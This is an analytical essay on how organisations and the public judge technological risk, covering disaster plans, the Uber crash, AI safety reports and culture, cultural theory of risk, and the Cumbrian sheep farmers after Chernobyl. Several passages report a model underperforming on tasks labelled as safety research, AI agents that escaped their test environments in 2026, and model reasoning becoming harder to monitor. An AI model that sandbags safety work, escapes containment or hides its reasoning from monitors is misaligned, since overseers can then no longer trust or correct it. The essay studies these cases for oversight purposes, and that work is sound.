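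### Plans for disasters nobody has handled

Organisations that cannot rule out a disaster often write a plan for one. The American sociologist Lee Clarke called some of these plans "fantasy documents", because the planners have never managed anything on that scale. They reassure themselves and everyone else by treating the catastrophe as a larger version of something manageable. Downer, citing work by Clarke and Perrow, notes that American evacuation procedures for nuclear plants were designed around small leaks.

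People may not behave as a plan assumes. During the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children living within five miles to leave. The advice applied to a few thousand people, but more than 100,000 left. An evacuation plan based only on those advised to leave would have badly underestimated the traffic.

One of Clarke's main examples is the oil industry's plan for a large spill in Alaska's Prince William Sound. When the Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989, the barge that was supposed to carry the clean-up equipment was out of service. Clarke did not think such planners were necessarily lying. A plan can win a regulator's approval and calm the public without anyone having to carry it out, so the planners may never discover that it doesn't work.

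Many AI developers now publish safety frameworks, in which they state what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Clarke's work suggests asking whether the staff have rehearsed the hard parts of these plans. For example, a developer that promises to shut down escaped agents could stage an escape without telling the people on duty and see how long they take to notice.

### Three million tasks

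AI developers can run enough tests to detect rare failures more easily than aircraft makers can. Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a model does serious harm in fewer than one in a million tasks. If p is the failure rate and n is the number of tasks, (1 − p)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, so n must be about 3/p. The model must therefore complete about three million tasks without a failure. If each task takes ten minutes, 10,000 copies of the model can finish in 50 hours.

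A model that fails once in a million tasks would still fail 1,000 times a day if people gave it a billion tasks a day. The developer also has to notice the failures during the test. If the checker, whether a person or another AI system, misses half of them, the test needs six million clean tasks instead of three million. And if a program generates all the tasks from 1,000 templates, the developer may learn little more from three million of them than from the first few thousand.

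Making the tasks resemble real use is harder. Suppose a model fails on one in ten million ordinary tasks, but on one in a hundred tasks of an odd kind that the testers never thought of. If one in a thousand real requests is of this kind, the model will fail about ten times in every million tasks in use. A test on three million ordinary tasks would have a 74% chance of finding no failures, and the developer would then wrongly conclude that the failure rate was below one in a million. Boeing made much the same mistake when it tested a dry fuselage for aircraft that would fly around Hawaii.

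Some users also look for failures on purpose, and they will find rare ones much sooner than chance would.

Unlike a material such as aluminium, a model may behave differently depending on what a task appears to be for. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* cites an experiment in which OpenAI gave its model matched coding tasks under two descriptions. The model completed about 16% of the items on a hidden checklist when OpenAI described the work as capabilities research, and about 10% when it described the work as safety research. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, said there was no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically. It may have found the safety tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse them openly. Either way, anyone who tested the model under only one description would have misjudged how it worked under the other.

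By Downer's criteria, AI shares aviation's advantage of extensive experience in use but lacks its stable designs. Popular models gather experience far faster than any aircraft, but by aviation standards each new model is closer to a new design like Concorde than to an updated 737. Developers replace models every few months, often after changing how they train them, so it is uncertain how much of the earlier experience still applies.

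### A pedestrian in Tempe

Uber's self-driving car programme had plenty of test data but still missed a common hazard. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) reconstructed the causes from 48 public documents, including the official investigation, Uber's own reviews and press reports.

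The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it lost the record of her earlier movements, which it needed to predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. But Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and the software was not designed to brake hard once a crash was imminent. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, which would probably have prevented a fatal collision. The human operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg.

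Macrae sorted the causes into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The last three cover, roughly, what the machine could do, what people knew about it and what they valued. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Its managers were reportedly keen to increase the miles the cars drove by themselves, a figure the industry and press followed closely. Staff worried about safety could not halt the tests. Near misses, including one in which a car drove on the pavement, reportedly went several days without review, until an experienced manager complained that the fleet was producing more incidents than the company could analyse.

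Uber's cars had driven this circuit about 50,000 times. Even without a failure, those drives would have shown only that the failure rate was below about one in 17,000 trips.

Turner's account fits the Uber crash better than Downer's idea of an epistemic accident. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from marked crossings, and they met such people regularly. This knowledge did not lead the engineers to fix the software, which was not designed to allow for the possibility that a pedestrian in the road was trying to cross it. Uber therefore had no good reason for its mistaken assumption, as Downer's definition would require. Macrae calls his five-part scheme provisional because it rests on one accident and partly on press reports.

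### What AI companies do with warnings

*Unsafe at any AUC* finds the same habits across much of the technology industry. Its title alludes to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's book on dangerous cars, and AUC is a standard measure of how well a model sorts cases into categories. A model can have a high AUC and still do harm. One American health system used a model to find patients who needed extra care, and the model's developers used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Because less had been spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, the model underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been watching for bias.

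The paper lists six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn. Organisations misjudge risks, reward growth over caution, and are always in a rush. They also discourage bad news. When a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt it, the bank changed the assumptions in its model. It collapsed about two and a half years later. Organisations also assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and they push responsibility down to whoever is operating the machine. After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide.

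According to the paper, an official critic is not enough, because colleagues discount dissent they see as part of the procedure. Critics need information, protection and influence, and the organisation has to agree beforehand that certain concerns will stop a launch. Such an agreement would have helped at Thiokol, where the engineers had to argue their case from the beginning on the evening before the launch.

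The paper is weaker on AI itself. It rejects discussion of existential risk from hypothetical future systems and treats AI as an ordinary subject for safety engineering. This is a useful warning against starting from scratch, but the agents that escaped in 2026 were real. Flight 243 also counts against the paper's claim that the hazards behind great disasters were known in advance.

Staff at AI companies have made similar complaints about culture. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes an essay in which Robinson said that the companies were not nearly careful enough and that new rules would not suffice without a change of culture. One person's account cannot show how a whole company behaves, but Robinson's job had been to describe the safety evidence to the public.

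METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

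That last doubt is the most serious, because a test provides little evidence if it would probably give the same result whether or not the danger existed. If the argument for safety depends mainly on what models cannot do, it gets weaker as models become more capable. The review was fairly light, as Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed their text, but it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions.

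The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low" and had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers it uses against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both facts, but in Vaughan's sequence NASA's engineers also officially acknowledged each danger before they accepted it. Disclosure therefore matters less than whether Anthropic has decided in advance which rating would make it stop.

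By its June 2026 progress report, METR had come to consider regular assessments of a whole company more promising than an assessment of one model at the time of release (METR, 2026). Vaughan's work supports this. An inspector who had examined the shuttle before a single flight would have found a risk that NASA had properly documented and accepted. One who came back every few months might have noticed that NASA was accepting much more damage than before.

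### Copying, rerunning and inspecting a model

Developers have a good reply to Downer. They can save a model, copy it and put it through the same situation thousands of times, whereas no engineer could rerun the accident at Three Mile Island with one valve changed. Copies of a model are also identical, which avoids the differences found between aircraft of the same design. The fuselage of Flight 243 failed partly because its glue was worse than the glue in the test fuselage.

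Anthropic made good use of this when it reran Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its break-in. The company could also search its records on a scale that no accident investigator has had. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), after an early search missed one incident, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Its results still depended on what the investigators told the software to look for and on how well Claude judged the transcripts.

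Testing an exact copy of a model does not guarantee that the results will apply when the model is used, because identical models can still have very different users, tools and instructions. In Anthropic's incidents, the company tested the model it meant to test, but everybody wrongly believed that the model's environment was offline.

Inspecting a model's internal workings could help more than testing, because researchers who understood why a model behaves as it does could predict how it would act in untested situations. Interpretability researchers have found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to particular concepts, and they can change a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening these patterns. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced some of the steps by which a model planned a rhyme or added two numbers. They said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter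 of the prompts they tried. Nobody has yet produced a complete account of how a leading model works.

Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this is becoming less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute warned that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what it shows when asked to. In most sessions where OpenAI's researchers first noticed GPT-6 Astra underperforming, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do so.

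For now, inspecting a model can give its developer a reason to stop, but it cannot show that the model is safe. Aircraft maintenance has a similar limit. Inspectors can find a crack as short as 0.04 inches and ground the aeroplane, but if they find nothing, they cannot tell whether the metal will begin to crack tomorrow or in twenty years.

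## How group culture selects which dangers to fear

No society can attend to every danger. Douglas and Wildavsky (1982) argued in *Risk and Culture* that each group therefore picks out the dangers that help it defend its way of life.

Douglas and Wildavsky used the example of the Lele of the Congo, whom Douglas had studied. The Lele lived with leprosy, tuberculosis and other serious diseases, but they worried most about lightning, infertility and bronchitis. They usually blamed these three on misconduct by somebody powerful, such as a village elder, so a villager who complained of bronchitis might also be accusing an elder. Douglas and Wildavsky thought that Americans' warnings about pollution and nuclear power were similar, because they also accused big business and government.

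A protest group's cause must also help keep the group together, as The New York Review of Books explained in its review of the book. Members can leave whenever they like, and a grave threat from outside gives them a reason to stay.

### Grid and group

Douglas classified ways of life on two dimensions. "Group" is how much people depend on a community they belong to. "Grid" is how far rank and fixed roles, such as those based on sex, age or office, limit what each person may do. Combining the two gives four outlooks, and people who hold them should react differently to a proposed nuclear power plant.

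| Outlook | Group | Grid | Likely view of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Strong | High | Safe enough if qualified officials license and supervise it |
| Egalitarianism | Strong | Low | Dangerous, because a few people profit and everyone is exposed |
| Individualism | Weak | Low | Worth building if it pays, and overregulation is the bigger threat |
| Fatalism | Weak | High | Not worth arguing about, because other people will decide |

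In this scheme, people can be cautious about some dangers and relaxed about others. A hierarchist who is relaxed about nuclear reactors may be alarmed by crime or the decline of the traditional family.

Scholars disagree about the fatalists. The American law professor Kahan writes in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* that he never understood how people could share fatalism as a way of life. In the fatalist quadrant, he puts the cowboy who resents the government but runs his own ranch as a strict hierarchy.

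Kahan also differs from Douglas and Wildavsky on why outlook affects belief. They thought that people hold certain fears because those fears sustain the group. Critics objected that a group's needs cannot by themselves cause anyone to believe something. Kahan's explanation starts with the individual. People risk losing their friends' respect if they contradict them on a subject the friends care about, so they unconsciously lean towards what their friends believe.

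### How much does outlook explain?

Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, published the first survey tests in the early 1990s, using data from San Francisco and Oakland. He measured each outlook on a separate scale. An individualist, for example, would agree that "private profit is the main motive for hard work". But people often scored high on opposing scales, and the theory makes no clear prediction about someone who is both a hierarchist and an egalitarian.

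In *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (1998), the Swedish psychologist Sjöberg reported that Dake's scales had explained only about 5% of the variation in how Europeans perceived risks. In France, Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris surveyed 1,022 people and found that outlook explained at most 6% of the variation.

The 5% is a small effect. If outlook and worry about nuclear waste both followed a bell curve, a person in the half of the population whose outlook predicts more worry would have about a 57% chance of being in the more worried half, compared with 50% for someone we knew nothing about.

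Sjöberg suspected that the scales might work better in the country where Dake had designed them, so he gave them to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. The scales explained 9.3% of the variation in concern about 36 social problems and 3.4% of the variation in ratings of 51 risks. They did best on subjects such as poverty and racial injustice, and were unremarkable on technology. Sjöberg concluded that cultural theory "simply is wrong". Even the 9.3% may be too high, because one of Dake's egalitarian statements was that racial injustice is a very serious problem, which is almost the same as one of the concerns the scale was supposed to explain.

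His own alternative explained nearly half of the variation in risk ratings, but it relied heavily on how highly each person rated all the other risks. People who worry about many things will probably worry about one more, but that does not explain why they worry.

Kahan and his colleagues replaced Dake's scales with two, one running from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism, so that each person has a single position. In a survey of 1,800 Americans, they studied why white men tend to rate risks lower than other people do. For environmental risks, the difference came entirely from white men with a hierarchical outlook.

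Researchers ran an experiment on nanotechnology, which about 80% of Americans knew little or nothing about. Among 1,850 people, those who received no information had similar views whatever their outlook, and about 61% thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Others read a balanced account of the risks and benefits, which drove their views apart. The researchers statistically estimated that 86% of hierarchical individualists who read it thought the benefits were greater, compared with only 23% of egalitarian communitarians.

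Sjöberg objected to comparing extreme groups, since a researcher can always choose groups extreme enough to show an effect. Such comparisons can indeed overstate the effect in the whole population, but Douglas and Wildavsky were mainly interested in activists and their opponents, who are not typical of it. One study that Sjöberg cites found that two political attitudes explained over 40% of the variation in views of nuclear risk among elite groups, including military officers and journalists. He could not reproduce this result in his church sample. Outlook may therefore matter much more among people who campaign about a hazard than among those who seldom think about it.

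In *Being fair to hierarchists*, Douglas warned Kahan and a colleague that it is hard to keep the observer's bias out of a survey on culture. Kahan's surveys identify hierarchists partly by whether they agree that society "has become too soft and feminine". A judge or a nun who respects rank and duty might well disagree, so the scale may partly measure resentments peculiar to American politics.

### Are the dangers only pretexts?

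Some readers took Douglas and Wildavsky to mean that environmentalists had invented their fears to attack industry. One library catalogue still describes the book as arguing that many Americans' concern for the environment "is not justified rationally". The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson later accused cultural theory of leading to climate science denial. Verweij, Ney and Thompson (2022), in *Cultural Theory's contributions to climate science*, replied that his evidence does not withstand closer examination.

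In *Risk and Blame* (1992), Douglas replied that the dangers are real and that she was studying how they become political. The Lele did catch bronchitis, and her theory was meant to explain why they blamed an elder for it and worried less about other diseases.

Cultural theory can answer the charge that it denies real hazards, but it leaves open whether a group has chosen the right ones to fear. John Adams argues in his handbook chapter *Risk and Culture* (2016) that all risk is perceived, but a dam can still burst when everyone expects it to hold. Like Luhmann's theory, cultural theory can help explain why a town argued about the dam, but it can't establish whether the dam is safe.

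### Outlook and opinions of AI

In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues applied scales like Kahan's to AI. They surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, measuring individualism and egalitarianism, and added measures of general risk aversion and scepticism about technology.

Their statistical model explained 26% of the variation in whether people thought AI would benefit society when it let these four values affect opinion directly, and 11% when it did not. For support for government regulation, the figures were 20% and 8%. Comparing these effects with Sjöberg's, which look much smaller, makes cultural theory seem better supported than it is. Only two of the four values come from Douglas's scheme, and the scale for scepticism includes the statement that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable",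 which people who are enthusiastic about AI are unlikely to agree with.

Individualists were more supportive of AI, as the theory predicts. But egalitarians were more supportive too, even of AI weapons, although they are usually suspicious of new technology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggested that people might expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. That is possible, but a cultural theorist could have explained egalitarian opposition to AI just as easily. The survey also predates ChatGPT and asked about uses such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, so it cannot show how outlook affects fear of extinction.

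A newer American study, *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), sorts people into types by their pattern of beliefs about AI's risks and benefits, then compares how much each type worries about road safety. It uses cultural theory to explain why worries about different hazards should go together. But people who worry about both AI and traffic may just be generally anxious, so a researcher would also have to measure their cultural outlook to test the theory.

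### The communities that study AI's dangers

Researchers who study harm from AI often identify with one of two fields. AI safety has focused on keeping capable systems under control and preventing catastrophe, while AI ethics has focused on harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It traces the community's ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future; and the study of existential risk.

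Ahmed and colleagues examined four ways the AI safety community forms and spreads its ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, get career advice there and join an AI company, while still taking research ideas from the forum. Large donations, including 2022 grants from a fund backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, helped the community grow. The fund closed when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community survived. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the community's members now influence industry, universities and government, and that people need to understand its culture to evaluate its claims.

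Ahmed and colleagues describe one community and chose not to examine AI ethics in depth, so their study can't show how unusual AI safety is. AI ethics also has its own conferences, favoured methods and moral commitments. The study appeared in a special issue that, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, accused a few industrialists of limiting what computer scientists can say. A cultural theorist would want to study the people behind that issue as well.

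Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two fields are by mapping co-authorship across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They used keywords and a language model to select these from 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

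Roytburg and Miller also stressed that very few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from the way researchers collaborate in general. Reachability is better evidence of a divide. Within five co-authorship steps, they could connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% they would expect by chance. The divide is real but far from complete, and 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

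AI ethics and AI safety may also be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. They found that the wording had become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers had moved closer to ethics ones. They noted that AI writing tools might be part of the reason, since these can make everybody's prose more alike.

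### Present harms against future ones

Some critics argue that talk of extinction diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI is already harming, many of them in marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. They contrast it with a complaint from engineers that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to use when building a model.

The distraction argument, that worry about extinction draws attention away from present harms, starts from Douglas and Wildavsky's premise that nobody can attend to everything. It also depends on extinction being unlikely. If the chance were substantial, someone worried about extinction could make the same complaint about money spent on fixing biased hiring software. The argument therefore can't replace an estimate of how likely and how bad each harm is.

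It is also weaker where one measure would help with both kinds of harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields worry about models that nobody can interpret, misleading benchmarks and weak governance. An auditor with access to a company's records could look for both discrimination and agents that had escaped their test environment. The break-ins of 2026 also make the distinction less clear, because they harmed real organisations in ways that safety researchers had already worried about.

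The names of the fields also don't make clear which harms each one covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition of AI safety as any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. By that definition a study of biased hiring software is safety research, but they point out that people in the field often use the term more narrowly.

### What each camp gains from its fears

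One camp stresses extinction, another stresses present harms, and a third argues that slowing AI down would postpone cures and economic growth. Douglas and Wildavsky's approach suggests what each camp might gain from the danger it chooses to stress.

People who fear extinction from AI belong to a scattered, voluntary community. A threat to everyone gives them a strong reason to stay and to put other goals aside. It also gives great authority to the few people who understand the technology, which a hierarchist would find natural.

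People who stress present harms see discrimination by a powerful company's software as confirming what egalitarians already believe about large companies. Their usual remedies, such as giving affected people a say, would spread power more evenly. They also have reason to distrust warnings of extinction, which might lead to a small group of experts controlling AI.

The case against delaying AI suits individualists because, if the worst danger is a cure that arrives ten years late, regulators are to blame and entrepreneurs are the rescuers.

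These sketches are plausible but easy to write, and they do not always fit the facts. Many people who fear extinction work at the companies they warn about, which is hard to explain if the group holds together by blaming outsiders. Researchers could test the sketches properly by measuring people's outlooks first, predicting which danger each person would stress, and then asking them.

Members of each camp already explain their opponents' views in a similar way. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) calls the claim that AI threatens human existence mainly an "ideological distraction" from the power of companies that profit from surveillance and computing. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records one speaker who attributed fear of extinction to men's anxiety about their status, and two who attributed it to a century of stories about robots. An opponent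 could reply that ethicists need discrimination to justify their jobs, or that investors fear delay because they own shares.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

None of these explanations shows that a fear is mistaken. Suppose a trade union warns that a factory's fumes are poisonous while its leaders are looking for an issue to use in a pay dispute. Their motive explains why they spoke up this year, but someone has to test the air to find out whether they are right. Likewise, the climate was warming even though egalitarians were disposed to believe it because it discredited industries they disliked.

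A group's suspect motive is a reason to give its warning less weight, but rarely a reason to lower our estimate of the danger. Suppose other evidence suggests a 10% chance that a danger is real. If the group would warn about it whether or not it was real, the warning is not evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 10%. If the group would give the warning 80% of the time when the danger is real and 40% of the time when it is not, the estimate should rise to about 18%. The warning should lower the estimate only if the group were more likely to give it when there was no danger, which is rarely plausible.

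A group's origins matter when outsiders cannot check the evidence themselves and have to rely on the group's judgement. Ahmed and colleagues' study is most useful in this situation. If twenty forecasters learned about AI on the same forum, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of twenty people who reached the same view separately. The same is true of twenty ethicists who review one another's papers, and of twenty investors who all heard the same sales pitch.

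## How sociologists compare expert and lay knowledge

People who cannot check a technical claim have to decide whose judgement to rely on. When the public rejects expert advice about a technology, scientists and officials have often blamed a lack of information, an explanation sociologists call the deficit model. It implies that people fear nuclear power because they do not understand reactors, so better teaching should make them less afraid.

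Surveys show little sign of general suspicion of science. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) reports a 2001 British poll in which 65% of people said they would generally trust scientists to tell the truth, compared with 17% for politicians. People were also content with microwave ovens and replacement hips. In a European survey, nuclear energy was the only technology that more people distrusted than trusted. Few people understand how either microwave ovens or nuclear reactors work, so ignorance alone cannot explain why they object to reactors.

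### Dread and the unknown

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how safe a technology needs to be by looking at the risks Americans already ran. He assumed that a society gradually reaches an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes. For each activity, he estimated the deaths per hour of exposure and compared them with the activity's monetary benefit. He concluded that for the same benefit, people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as living near a power station. He also thought that acceptable risk rose with about the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make about eight times the risk acceptable.

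Starr's method treats any risk that people already tolerate as acceptable. For example, he attributed about four deaths a year to each million-kilowatt conventional power station and used that figure as a standard for nuclear plants. But most people had never heard of those deaths, and a miner with no other job available had not really agreed to the risk.

In a 1978 study, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses to rate the risks and benefits of thirty activities and technologies. The participants also scored each one on nine qualities, such as whether people chose the risk, whether they could control it and whether it was new. Many of these scores rose and fell together, so the researchers could summarise most of the pattern with two dimensions.

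In Slovic's later work, a hazard scores high on "dread" if people see it as uncontrollable, involuntary, unfair and able to kill many people at once. It scores high on "unknown" if it is new, if nobody can see it, if its effects are delayed and if scientists do not understand it well. Nuclear power scored very high on both, while bicycles scored low on both. The risks people choose tend to be familiar ones that kill one person at a time, so Starr's thousandfold difference may have less to do with choice than he thought.

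Slovic and his colleagues compared how lay people and fifteen professional risk assessors ranked the risks of thirty activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. The experts ranked it twentieth, below swimming and bicycles. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year, but the lay ratings did not.

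League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest death toll of all thirty items for an average year, although the deficit model would predict a large overestimate. But they thought an enormous number of people could die in a disastrous year. Part of the disagreement was therefore about what to count, as with the two towns in the first section, whose factories have the same expected loss. The rest was about how bad a reactor accident might be, a factual question on which the lay respondents could have been wrong.

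Researchers who repeated the 1978 survey almost forty years later, with a more varied group of Americans, found practically the same ranking of hazards, though dread had become more important. These results describe averages, however. Sjöberg, who also criticised cultural theory for explaining so little, objected that dread and novelty are much better at explaining why the average person fears reactors more than bicycles than why one neighbour fears reactors more than another.

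### Three weeks in Cumbria

In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Wynne studied people who were dealing with a hazard, rather than asking people to rate hazards on a form as psychologists did. He and his colleagues interviewed sheep farmers in the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, where thunderstorms in May 1986 had washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl out of the air.

Scientists and political leaders at first dismissed the effects of the fallout as negligible. Then, on 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several upland areas, including Cumbria. Scientists were confident that the ban would last only about three weeks. The farmers could manage that, because hardly any hill lambs are ready for sale before late August.

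The forecast depended on the caesium leaving the grass. A lamb on clean pasture loses half the caesium in its body in roughly ten days, so three weeks would remove about three-quarters of it. Radioactive decay was too slow to help, because caesium-137, the longer-lived of the two forms in the fallout, takes thirty years to lose half its radioactivity. The scientists were relying on the soil to bind the caesium after the rain had washed it in, and so keep it out of the grass.

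The scientists had taken this idea from studies of alkaline clay, which binds caesium chemically so that plants cannot absorb it. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil. Researchers had studied how such soil eroded and how deep substances sank into it, but not whether caesium stayed chemically mobile there. Caesium did stay mobile, so roots took it up, sheep ate the grass, and the caesium returned to the soil, where plants could absorb it again. The scientists identified this mistake only at some point in the next two years.

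After the three weeks, the government indefinitely extended the ban, which then covered more than 4,000 British farms. By September it had cut the restricted area in Cumbria from about 500 farms to a crescent of 150, which were still restricted when Wynne published his study six years after the accident. The authorities did not lift the last controls on British sheep until 2012, 26 years after they began.

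### What the farmers knew

The extended ban threatened to ruin the farmers, because hill farms have very little grass in the valley and must sell their lambs before it runs out. The government allowed farmers to sell contaminated lambs if they marked them, but the marks made the price collapse. Lowland farmers bought the lambs cheaply, kept them on clean grass until the caesium had gone, and sold them at a large profit.

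Scientists were confident that the levels would soon fall and advised the hill farmers to wait. Farmers who took this advice had to buy extra feed, and some lost their compensation because they had not sold within the required period. Officials also suggested keeping lambs on the cleaner valley pasture for longer. One farmer told Wynne that this would turn the valley into a desert within days and damage the following year's lambs too. Another had listened in disbelief as an official talked about feeding sheep straw.

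The clearest case is an experiment with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread different amounts of it on plots of hillside and fenced sheep into each plot to compare the effects. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, but later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

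The farmers also saw how scientists produced official numbers. One described testing 500 sheep in a day with a radiation counter, which somebody had to hold against the rear end of an animal that kept jumping about. On another day, thirteen or fourteen sheep failed. The man with the counter tested those again and got the number down to three. Repeating a difficult measurement may not have been improper, but the farmer could see that the results were much less certain than official statements made them sound.

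### Why the farmers stopped trusting the scientists

The restricted crescent lay close to Sellafield, a large nuclear site on the Cumbrian coast. In 1957 a reactor there had caught fire and spread caesium over much the same hills, and the authorities had kept much about the fire secret. Many farmers suspected that Sellafield had contaminated their land long before Chernobyl.

Scientists replied that they could tell Chernobyl caesium from Sellafield caesium. Reactor fuel contains caesium-134 as well as caesium-137, and caesium-134 loses half its radioactivity in only about two years. Fallout from Chernobyl's fresh fuel had about twice as much radiation from caesium-137 as from caesium-134. This ratio rises as the material ages, and after about five years it reaches the ten to one that scientists considered typical of Sellafield. At public meetings they presented this as a clear distinction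 showing that Sellafield was not to blame. Later they admitted that only about half of the caesium they had measured was from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

When the interviewers asked farmers why they doubted the isotope evidence, many talked about the fire. Wynne eventually recognised this as an answer to his question, because the farmers could not test the isotopes themselves and were judging the people who had. The authorities had misled them before, and had just been confidently wrong twice about the sheep. The farmers also asked the agriculture ministry for caesium readings taken on the hilltops before Chernobyl. The ministry sent figures from after the accident, and then figures from the coast. The farmers concluded that it was either hiding the hilltop readings or had never taken any.

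Wynne's main claim is that lay people judge institutions as well as hazards, and are right to do so. He wrote that the farmers judged the scientists by whether their predictions came true, whether they listened to people with other kinds of knowledge, whether they admitted mistakes, and whose interests they served. The farmers fit Beck's description of people who distrust experts but still depend on them.

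The farmers' method could mislead them. One farmer believed that steam from Sellafield's cooling towers had contaminated the hills, because contamination was worst where the steam seemed to touch them. Some farmers also accused the scientists both of knowing all along how long the caesium would last and of being too arrogant to realise that they didn't know, which can't both be true of the same forecast. An untrustworthy institution can also be right about a particular isotope, as this one was in saying that much of the caesium was new.

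Wynne went further and argued that trust depends on social identity, and that scientists who ignored the farmers' skills threatened their sense of who they were. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* was sceptical of this interpretation, and a series of bad forecasts does seem enough to explain most of the distrust. Identity is more useful for explaining why the farmers kept quiet. Many had relatives or neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and they refused to voice their suspicions of the site in media interviews, so an opinion poll might have recorded them as having no view.

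### Patients who learned the science

The farmers had useful knowledge but could not get the scientists to use it. American AIDS activists had more success in the late 1980s, partly because they learned to speak to scientists in scientific terms. The sociologist Steven Epstein wrote about them in *Impure Science* (1996).

At that time, people with AIDS could often get a new drug only by joining a clinical trial, in which half the patients might receive a placebo. Researchers also wanted patients who were taking no other medicines, so they could tell what the new drug did. Many patients were too ill to accept either condition. Some had their pills analysed to find out whether they were getting the drug, or shared pills with other patients so that everyone got at least some of the drug. Others secretly took additional medicines. These practices could muddle the results of a trial that seemed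 rigorously designed.

Activists realised that this gave them a scientific argument as well as a moral one, because trials that patients were willing to follow would produce better data. To make the argument, they studied virology and statistics, compiled glossaries and went to conferences. Some researchers thought the activists had a point, since doctors need to know how a drug works in patients who also take other medicines. Activists eventually won seats on the committees that planned federally funded trials.

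Epstein described how the activists who had mastered the science grew apart from those who had not, so the movement came to have its own experts and lay people. Some activists who had campaigned for faster drug approval later argued, much like the scientists they had once opposed, that regulators were approving drugs on too little evidence.

### Who counts as an expert?

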